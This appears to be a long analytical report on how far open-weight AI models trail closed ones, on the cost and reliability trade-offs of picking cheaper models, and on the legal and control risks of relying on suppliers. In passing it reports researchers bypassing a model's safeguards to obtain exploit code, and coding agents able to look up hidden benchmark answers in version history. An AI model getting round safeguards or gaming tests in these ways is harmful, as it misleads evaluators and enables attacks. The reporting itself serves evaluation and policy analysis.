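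Epoch AI's capability scores show that the gap can grow even as catch-up times fall. The table uses the May 2026 edition of the index to compare five open-weight models with the best closed model available on the day each was released.

| Open-weight release | Score | Best closed model that day | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | o3 | 147.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 1.6 |
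| DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 6.1 |

The time an open-weight model took to catch up with a proprietary one fell from 8.5 months to 4.8 between R1-0528 and Kimi K2.6, but the distance to the frontier did not shrink. When R1-0528 passed o1-preview in May 2025, it was 5.1 points behind o3. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, it was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro.

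Each score is uncertain by several points, so the very small gap in July 2025 may be partly due to luck. The gap then widened because Gemini 3 Pro raised the top proprietary score by about three points in November 2025, and no open-weight release that winter made up the difference. Mozilla puts the gap at five points on 1 September 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. This looks more like a cycle than a steady widening or narrowing.

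Mozilla itself is more optimistic about the trend, based on measurements by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon, which is about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla fitted growth curves to these horizons and found that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed models, but that their horizon doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

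A lag in months can be turned into a difference in task length:

- ratio of closed to open horizon = 2^(lag ÷ closed doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

If the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model of the same date can handle one of about 7 hours, a gap of 0.8 doublings in task length. At Mozilla's growth rates, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Open-weight models would therefore gain about 0.075 doublings a month (1 ÷ 3.9 − 1 ÷ 5.5) and catch up in a little under 11 months.

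There is reason to doubt that they will. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, July 2026) put the doubling time for AI models on software tasks at about 4 months, without separating open models from closed ones. If closed models are now doubling at that pace, Mozilla's slower figure for them may reflect earlier years, when all progress was slower. Open-weight models would then be keeping pace rather than catching up. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and the 4.4-month lag is better supported than the difference in growth rates.

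A single strong release can also make the gap look closed when it has closed only for some kinds of work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks after his statement as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But Kimi K3 had caught up mainly in coding. In October the best open-weight model at cyber tasks was still six to seven months behind, which is within Amodei's range.

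### A forecast for 3 December 2026

In June 2026, Dborin, an engineer at the AI company Doubleword, published *Prediction*, which tracks the backward-looking lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index over time. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and extending that trend in a straight line put it at zero around 3 December 2026.

Dborin did not believe the result and repeated the calculation for all 18 datasets that Artificial Analysis offered. The average lag across them was just under five months, and the trend was almost flat. Much of the difference between the two results came from the coding index, where open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other datasets, their lag had grown moderately.

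The lag was not zero on 3 December. On that day Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier, or about three months. The flat average was nearer the mark than the falling line, though it was almost two months too long. (Raschka used Artificial Analysis's newer Progress Index, so this is not a strict test of either forecast.)

For a few days, the falling line was nearly right on the index that Dborin had used. When Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October, it ranked second, 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, which was less than two months old. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, in which tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the total, and the gap between the two models widened to 12 points. Kimi's weights were not yet public, and the best downloadable models were 26 points behind.

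Part of the explanation is probably that open-weight developers had been training towards the old public tests. But Kimi K3.1 Pro did worst, relative to the leaders, on two tests that Artificial Analysis does not describe as private. It scored 37% on a revised version of the exam-style test Humanity's Last Exam, where Opus 5.5 scored 68%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a new test of research work in a terminal, it scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Kimi came first, with 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding in a terminal and was already in the index. So the new version of the index also gave more weight to broad knowledge and scientific work, where open-weight models are weak, and less to the kind of task on which they had caught up.

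The forecasts in scaling01's analysis depend on the choice of index in the same way. They compare Chinese with American models, but the best Chinese model at the time, Kimi K3, was open-weight. On the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind, and the trend lines were projected to cross in late 2027. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, it was about five months behind, and the projected lines never crossed.

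The same analysis includes one of the few estimates of the forward-looking lag. It estimates that Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026. The range is roughly nine to 14 months, and the 11-month estimate is about twice the backward-looking lag on the same index.

Fitting a straight line to past lags doesn't show why the lag exists. If the line reached zero, extending it further would put open-weight models ahead by a growing margin, and there is no reason to expect that unless whatever holds them back has changed.

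### What sets the lag

The most obvious handicap is a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Developers need it to train large models, serve customers and run experiments, and experiments take up most of the computing budget at AI companies.

The lag is much smaller than that difference in resources might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5. Its figure for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as many. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

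*Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways a developer with little computing power could compensate: inventing better methods, copying other developers' methods, or learning from other developers' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps that developer more than it helps a better-equipped one. If both become twice as efficient, a tenfold difference between them remains.

Poorer developers probably have no advantage in finding better methods. Scarcity can push a company towards bold ideas that save computing power, and DeepSeek has produced several. But testing ideas takes experiments, which use computing power, and some inventions help more at larger scale. The richer companies also pay staff more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the OpenAI and Anthropic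 salaries are roughly twice as high.

Copying a method is usually faster than inventing one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. But even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it, which might take three months, and closed developers would keep improving in that time. This partly explains why the lag rarely falls below a few months. Closed developers can copy too, and more easily, because open-weight developers often publish their methods.

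Developers usually learn from another company's model by distillation. In current usage, this means sending a large number of questions to a stronger model and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

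Epoch AI judges that distillation could save a developer several times the computing power, though probably not ten times. The savings vary widely between tests and shrink as the model being trained gets smaller. On the science test GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may do well on familiar benchmarks and worse elsewhere, which fits the difference between public and private results.

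Open-weight developers who rely on distillation also have to wait for closed developers to release their models, because they can distill only models they can access. A closed developer can slow them down by withholding its strongest model or limiting it to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

A growing share of a model's skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Copied answers are of limited use for this. A developer needs computing power and environments for the model to practise in, which are simulated workplaces or programming projects with an automatic check on the result. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 11 points higher than Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index then in use, a gain made in just over three months. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the two have the same underlying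 model and differ mainly in their later training. Moonshot credits the improvement to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

Reinforcement learning could narrow or widen the lag. An open-weight developer can build environments that resemble public benchmarks fairly cheaply, and coding suits this especially well because public code is plentiful and a computer can check the results. Environments that resemble a bank's or a hospital's work are harder to build without customers in those industries, and closed developers have more such customers. This would explain why open-weight models have nearly caught up on coding tests but remain well behind in other areas.

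Closed developers also hold finished models back before release, mainly for safety testing, but Cloutier and colleagues point out that the practice is not new. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after it finished training the model. The researchers assume that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would make the wait until the release of Fable 5 114 days. Delays therefore cannot explain why catch-up times have fallen since 2023, because if closed developers now wait less, open-weight developers should, if anything, appear further behind.

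### The case for perpetual catch-up

Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, argues that none of these forces is likely to end the race soon. Every four to six months, a new open-weight model sets off claims that the gap has never been smaller, which he finds overblown. He wrote in February 2026 that the gap was steady at about six months, and he expected the best open-weight models to stay six to nine months behind.

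Lambert admits that open-weight developers have done better than he expected, given the resources of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He argues that closed developers keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and that their own sense of which capabilities matter is a better guide than public benchmarks. By the time an open-weight model can do a task cheaply, customers who want the best have moved on to a harder one.

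He thinks open-weight developers would need a fundamental innovation to take the lead, such as a way to merge and exchange specialised parts of models or to make training a hundred times cheaper. He thinks this is most likely to happen in China, because its laboratories openly build on one another's work.

For most of 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by three to five months on general indexes, a shorter lag than Lambert predicted. On cyber tasks and private tests, the lag has been within his range or slightly longer. His broader claim has held up well so far, since no open-weight model has led the general indexes, and each time one came close, a new closed model extended the lead again.

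The gap in computing power may now grow. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. For this reason, Epoch AI thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years. It is less sure about the longer run, when China may make more of its own chips. Closed developers can also use their best models to speed up their research before anyone else can use them. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

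### Whether developers will keep publishing weights

Open-weight models can stay close to the frontier only if companies able to build such models keep giving them away, and several have changed their minds about doing so. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. In October it released the more advanced Muse Wonder, also closed, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, points out that neither the model for sale nor the free one earns Meta any money directly.

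Alibaba has moved in the same direction. It published the weights of the Qwen models that made it popular with developers, but Epoch AI lists the larger Qwen3-Max (September 2025) and Qwen 3.6 Plus (March 2026) as available only through an API. Alibaba's entry in *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, Artificial Analysis' comparison of open-weight models, has 27 billion parameters and scores 20, compared with 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

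Both companies now sell access to their strongest models and use weaker open-weight ones to attract developers. If every AI company did this, open-weight models would continue to improve, but their lag would depend on how long each company chose to wait before releasing an open-weight model comparable to its strongest.

Other companies have switched from closed to open releases. Baidu published the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models after DeepSeek-R1 showed how much attention an open release could attract. Moonshot still publishes the weights of its best models, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) calls K3.1 Pro the company's flagship.

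Safety concerns could restrict releases even if companies want to make them. In October, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write such attacks before publishing it, which may leave open-weight models further behind in cyber capability. Mozilla reports that politicians in Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

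The open frontier currently depends on very few companies. In Artificial Analysis's comparison, the next-best open-weight model after Kimi K3.1 Pro is Tencent's Hy4, which is 11 points behind with 35, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 33 and GLM-5.3 with 32. If Moonshot kept its next model closed, firms that already run Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep using it, but they would have to pay for a closed model to get anything better until another open-weight developer caught up.

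## When a less capable model is good enough for production work

A firm can do well with a less capable model because much of its work does not need the best one. Whether to use a cheaper model for a task depends on how often it fails at that task, how much each failure costs and how much money the model saves.

### The cost of a failure

The expected cost of giving a task to a model is:

C = c + (1 − p)L

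Here c is the cost of running the model, p is its success rate and L is the cost of a failure. L covers the time people spend finding and correcting the mistake, plus any harm it does before they find it.

Suppose a better model costs c₂ and succeeds at rate p₂, while a cheaper one costs c₁ and succeeds at rate p₁. The cheaper model has the lower expected cost when:

L < (c₂ − c₁) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)

In the cybersecurity tests described earlier, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, a difference of $9.05. If Opus succeeded 5 percentage points more often, the break-even failure cost would be $9.05 ÷ 0.05 = $181. GLM-5.2 would be the better choice for tasks where a failure costs less than that, and Opus for the rest.

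The 5 points are only an illustration. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models always solved, so their success rates did not differ and GLM-5.2 would be the better choice there however expensive a failure was. On harder tasks, the break-even point depends heavily on the gap in success rates.

| Assumed gap in success rate | Break-even failure cost |
|---|---|
| 1 point | $905 |
| 5 points | $181 |
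| 20 points | $45 |

(AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so actual bills may differ.)

The same formula gives a firm's required quality, its minimum success rate for a task. If the firm can get the task done some other way for H dollars, it will use the model only when C is less than H. The success rate must then be above:

1 − (H − c) ÷ L

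Suppose an employee could do a task for $20, including the cost of the employee's mistakes, and GLM-5.2 could do it for $6.12. If a failure costs $20, because someone glances at the result and throws it away, the model needs to succeed only 31% of the time to be worth using. That rises to 93% if a failure costs $200 and 99.3% if it costs $2,000. A firm could therefore sensibly accept a model that fails half the time at one job and reject a model that fails one time in a hundred at another.

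In practice, L is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A mistake that goes unnoticed for months may cost far more than one that software catches immediately, and an average is a poor guide to rare disasters. Some firms also face legal limits that apply regardless of how much they would save.

### Tests on a firm's own work

Public benchmarks do not measure p for a firm's own tasks. Databricks, a data and AI company, therefore built a coding benchmark from changes its engineers had already made to a codebase of several million lines (Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*, July 2026).

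The researchers started from recent pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. They kept only changes that people had written, that touched only a few modules and that came with good tests. For each one, they wrote a prompt that stated the goal without hinting at the solution, and they hid the tests from the agent. The agent had to make the change, and it passed if its code passed those tests. The researchers checked each task by hand and rewrote some tests that would have rejected a valid alternative solution. They did not use another model to judge the answers because they had found that this rewards code for sounding right.

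Some early scores looked suspiciously high. The original solution was still in the project's version history, where an agent could look it up, so the researchers blocked access to the history during each run.

GLM-5.2 was in the top of three capability tiers, statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.8, and cost $1.28 per task compared with $1.94 for Opus. Opus costs about 1.7 times as much per token as Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 5 used 1.9 times as many tokens and cost $2.09 per task. It also passed only 81% of the tasks, compared with 87% for Opus. Opus was therefore a better choice than Sonnet 5 however much a failure cost, but a firm comparing prices per token would have missed this.

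GLM-5.2 can tie statistically with Opus and still fail often enough to cancel its savings. It saved 66 cents per task, so if its success rate were two percentage points lower than Opus's, the savings would disappear once the average failure cost more than $33. That is about 20 minutes of work for an engineer who costs $100 an hour. Detecting a two-point difference reliably can take thousands of tasks, so a benchmark may not show which model is cheaper overall, even when it shows that both are good.

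Amazon's internal engineering tests were much less favourable, with Kimi K3.1 Pro 27 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The two companies tested different models on different code, and Databricks used only self-contained changes, which may be easier. The gap also varies widely by field. AI Founders' *Open Models Now Match the Frontier on Code* (2026), summarising Hugging Face's autumn report, puts open-weight models one point behind Claude Fable 5 on coding and 50 points behind GPT-6 Astra on science.

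Gaba and colleagues also found that about a quarter of Databricks engineers' requests to coding agents were of low complexity and about 60% were of medium complexity, yet the engineers were using the most expensive models by default. Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the app-building company Anything, similarly told Gillin that "most agent work isn't hard."

For the simple requests, however, Databricks decided to make more use of closed models in the class of Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini. A firm that has been paying for more capability than it needs can switch to a smaller closed model, so open-weight models have to compete with these as well as with frontier models.

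### What buyers choose

Usage records show which models people pick when they pay for them. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud with Artificial Analysis scores, scaled from 0 to 1. For each kind of work, they calculated the average score of the models people used on OpenRouter in the 30 days to 6 December 2025.

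Models used for programming had the highest average score, 0.51, but the best available model scored above 0.7. The average was 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Role-play, one of the largest uses on OpenRouter, also relied on models well below the frontier. Across all uses, 90% of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less.

The prices people paid varied even more than the scores. Users doing search engine optimisation paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, compared with $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. The low price for legal work is surprising, because legal mistakes can be very expensive. These users may have been doing low-stakes work, such as sorting documents, or they may have checked the results themselves. Either way, the industry alone is a poor guide to the quality a task requires. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately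 start-ups and app developers, so a bank or a hospital may choose differently.

Price alone does not explain which models people choose. Demirer and colleagues found open-weight models to be nearly 90% cheaper than closed models with the same score, yet closed models still handled most of the tokens. Either the scores don't measure something that customers value, or customers distrust open-weight models for other reasons, such as brand or support.

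In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what each model cost to run on the science test GPQA Diamond, multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price on offer. They then looked for the models that no other model beat on both cost and accuracy. In November 2025, most of these models were open-weight at low and medium cost, while the ones with the fewest errors were mostly closed. On this test at least, a buyer who could tolerate some errors would usually have got the best value from an open-weight model, but one who wanted the fewest possible errors would have needed a closed model.

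The study also found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, while the cost of running the frontier models rose by a factor of three to 18. These trends move the break-even failure cost in opposite directions. If both models in the AISI example became five times cheaper and kept the same success rates, it would fall from $181 to $36, and the more accurate model would be worth using for many more tasks. If only the more accurate model became more expensive, the break-even failure cost would rise.

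机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Financial Times reporting, includes an estimate from Vinay Kuruvila, chief technology officer of the dating app Tinder. He believes current frontier models such as OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable are already good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks. In January, Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI over the year, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. It has started sending some requests from ordinary users to open-weight models.

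Kuruvila's 90% describes closed frontier models. It implies that open-weight models could do the same share of Tinder's work once they reach the level those closed models had in early October, provided Tinder's needs stay the same. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Fable 5.1, the newest Fable in early October. Matching scores on a general index don't guarantee equal results on Tinder's tasks, but the estimate suggests that further progress at the frontier matters for only a small part of the company's work.

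For a narrow task, a firm may not need a large model. *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports that Intercom, which makes customer service software, was spending $250,000 a month on GPT for a single summarising task before it switched to a fine-tuned Qwen model with only 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning raises p for the one task the firm cares about, and losses on other tasks do not matter if the model is used only for that one. Fine-tuning is common among customers of Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* cites Fireworks' claim that over 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data.

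Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, is a more demanding case. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that model costs drove Harvey's gross margin from about 50% to minus 50% by June, and that the margin turned positive after the company built a model on Kimi K3. The recovery reflects lower costs but doesn't measure the quality of the new model's work. If the model makes more mistakes, lawyers will later spend more time correcting them or Harvey will lose customers.

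### Reliability

A model that can do a task will not necessarily do it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this inconsistency with questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The test has 136 families of four similar questions, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get a whole family right in 16 tries, four for each question.

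| Model, at its highest effort setting | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Every model in the table would get at least one of the 16 tries right in more than 98% of families, so scoring each model on its best try would barely separate them. Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 tries must be right.

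All 29 models in the study are closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the results cannot show whether open-weight models are more or less reliable than closed ones with similar scores. The study found that two models whose average scores are a few points apart, as those of many open-weight and closed models are, can differ much more in consistency.

Whether a model fails consistently or occasionally also matters. If every try by Opus 5.5 had an independent 91.2% chance of success, it would get all 16 tries right only 23% of the time. It does much better because its failures cluster on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. A firm can find the consistent failures by testing and keep those requests away from the model. Occasional failures are harder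 to catch in advance, so the firm has to check the answers in use or accept the errors.

Cheaper models and settings can be less consistent. At its low effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score fell by only about three points, to 94.9%, but the share of questions it answered correctly on all 16 tries fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. However, Google's mid-priced Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% on all 16 tries, compared with 80.5% for the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, and did no worse at low effort. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already answered wrong, so everyday failure rates should be lower. A firm comparing a cheap model with an expensive one would still benefit from running each test case several times.

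### Long tasks and the software around the model

A small difference in reliability per step becomes a large one over a long task. If an agent must get n steps right in a row and each succeeds independently with probability s, the whole task succeeds with probability sⁿ. Over 50 steps, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step finishes 61% of the time, and one that is 98% reliable finishes 36% of the time. With AISI's $9.05 saving, that gap of about 24 percentage points would cut the break-even failure cost to about $38.

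Agents do better than this calculation suggests when they notice and correct their mistakes, and worse when an early error makes later steps harder. Kelly and colleagues cite research showing that agents' consistency has improved more slowly than their accuracy, which suggests that unreliable steps remain a problem even as scores rise.

AISI's small set of simulated cyberattacks fits this pattern, since GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on them than on separate tasks. In the 32-step attack, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6, but the saving is little use to a customer who needs the later steps. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 per run but didn't get as far as GLM-5.2.

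Agents also depend on their harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory of earlier steps. Closed developers build their own, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They can train a model to work well with its harness, and they learn from large numbers of users. SemiAnalysis's staff prefer Claude to Kimi K3 partly because of Claude Code.

Databricks' measurements do not show such an advantage in quality. Gaba and colleagues ran the same models in Claude Code or Codex and in Pi, a simpler harness. The quality was the same, but the cost per task differed more than twofold in some cases, mainly because Pi sent the model about a third as much text at each turn. Changing the harness can therefore save a firm as much as changing the model.

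For coding, at least, customers can also combine a closed developer's harness with an open-weight model. Databricks' coding comparison, updated in November, covers models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and shows each one in either Claude Code or Codex, whichever suits it better. Closed developers may keep a larger advantage in ready-to-use products, for customers who do not want to assemble and maintain the parts themselves.

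### Routing

A firm can route each request to the cheapest model likely to meet the required quality. At AISI's costs, a firm that sent 90% of its tasks to GLM-5.2 and the rest to Opus 4.6 would pay an average of $7.03 per task, 54% less than using Opus for everything.

The simplest routers follow fixed rules, such as sending all translation to one model. Others estimate the difficulty of each request before choosing. A third approach is to try the cheap model first, check its answer and pass only the failures to the better model. If checking is free and accurate, this costs less than going straight to the better model whenever:

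c₁ < p₁ × c₂

For GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the condition holds if GLM succeeds more than 40% of the time. Most firms would require a much higher success rate from a model working alone, but the check reduces the cost of a failure to the price of a second attempt.

*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes a banking-benchmark experiment that adapted the instructions to each model's weaknesses and, in one version, sent difficult situations to a larger model. The 7% figure doesn't include developers' time, so a firm with few requests may spend more building such a system than it saves. The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which is easy for code that comes with tests and hard for summaries or advice.

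The telecoms company AT&T uses routing on a large scale. Its router weighs the speed, cost and required quality of each prompt and can change models mid-conversation, according to GSMA Intelligence's *AT&T charts a new course with OTel 2.0*. It also accounts for caching, the storage of input that a model has already read. A new model would have to read the whole conversation at the full price, which for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is 50 times the price of cached input. Switching to a cheaper model late in a long conversation can therefore cost more than keeping the current one.

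PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) reports that routing cut AT&T's costs for coding and some other tasks by up to 56%. GSMA Intelligence cites a company claim of savings of up to 90%. Both figures are upper limits, so the average saving is probably smaller. Uber's cost per AI request fell by 34% and its cost per session by 52%, but The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* lists open-weight models as only one of several changes that produced the savings.

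It is less clear how many firms route their requests this way. In Azure's records up to mid-2025, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in a given month. Most of the others had over 90% of their usage on one model, which looks more like experimenting than routing. More recently, the networking company F5 reported that organisations use an average of seven models and that 52% of them chain or orchestrate several, according to International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026). Routing has probably become more common, but the two results are compatible, because a firm can use seven models and still do nearly all its work with one.

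### Whether required quality rises

Open-weight models may never catch up with what customers want if better models keep raising their expectations. Lambert's argument about perpetual catch-up depends partly on expectations rising in this way, and records from 2025 seem to support that premise. Demirer and colleagues found that the median token on OpenRouter came from a model scoring 0.30 in January and 0.44 in December. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose.

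But customers may use a better model without needing one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was priced much like its predecessor, so customers had little reason to stay with the older model. Prices per token on OpenRouter stayed roughly level during 2025 while the models improved, so customers got more capability for the same money. Customers also choose models out of habit, as engineers at Databricks did when they used expensive models for simple work.

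For an existing task, the required quality rises only if a failure becomes more expensive or the alternative becomes cheaper or better. Competition can cause both. If a rival's customer service agent hardly ever makes mistakes, customers may leave a firm whose agent makes a few, which makes failures more expensive for that firm. Kelly and colleagues expect people to count more skills as basic over time, until they take consistent results for granted even on difficult mathematics and coding.

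Many tasks stay much the same. A call transcript that was good enough for AT&T last year is probably still good enough, and Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy* reports that the company is moving its older uses of AI from closed models to open ones. Meanwhile, its total use has grown from 8 billion to 45 billion tokens a day. Better models add new, harder work while older work moves to cheaper models. The share of work that open-weight models can do will grow only if older work moves to them, or expands, faster than new work arrives.

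## Control, trust and law in the choice of a model

A model that is cheap and accurate enough for a task can still be the wrong choice for a firm. The firm may hold data that it cannot send to a supplier, or fear that the supplier will change or withdraw the model. It may also distrust the developer or lack the staff to run a model itself. These concerns make open-weight models more attractive to some firms and less attractive to others.

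### Owning a model or renting one

A firm that runs a model on its own hardware can keep its data there, fine-tune the model as it likes and decide when to replace it. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) compares this to owning instead of renting. Its author works for Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, so this is partly a supplier's argument.

Closed developers answer privacy concerns with contracts and certificates. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, concedes that closed models still lead here because the paperwork comes with them. Its examples are SOC 2 security audits, compliance with HIPAA (the American law on health records) and zero data retention (the supplier does not store what customers send). For many firms, such a contract may give enough protection with far less work than self-hosting. It does not help a firm whose rules forbid data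 to leave its own systems. A firm that uses an open-weight model through a third-party host also sends its data out, so it needs a contract too.

Contracts may do less to stop a supplier from changing the service. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic restricted customers' ability to edit conversation history. Anthropic wanted to stop rivals from distilling Claude, but acknowledged that its new defences could disrupt legitimate users.

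### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The clearest case of a supplier withdrawing a model came in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

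The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Under American export law, giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

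The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order deprived paying customers of an ability that anyone could still get from downloaded weights.

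On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic had added a stricter filter, which flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging and passes them to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

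A firm running its own copy of an open-weight model would have avoided both the interruption and the new filter. But the suspension probably did little direct damage to production systems, because customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available. A firm can also get much of the same protection by keeping a second closed model ready.

The legal risk is harder to dismiss, because the order came without notice and affected customers who had done nothing wrong. It was the second government action against Anthropic's products that year. In February, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, which stopped the Defense Department and its partners from using its products. Open weights reduce this risk but do not remove it. A government can order hosts to stop offering a model or forbid firms from using it, though it would struggle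 to find every private copy.

### Running a model without a supplier

A firm that hosts its own model takes over work that the developer of a closed model would otherwise do. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring, adversarial testing and enforcing the firm's own policies as part of this work. The firm also needs enough hardware to hold the model and people who can keep it running.

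Mozilla and SlashData asked 1,411 developers what makes open models difficult to use. The table shows some of their answers.

| Obstacle | All regions | North America | Western Europe and Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% | 27% | 20% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% | 26% | 27% |
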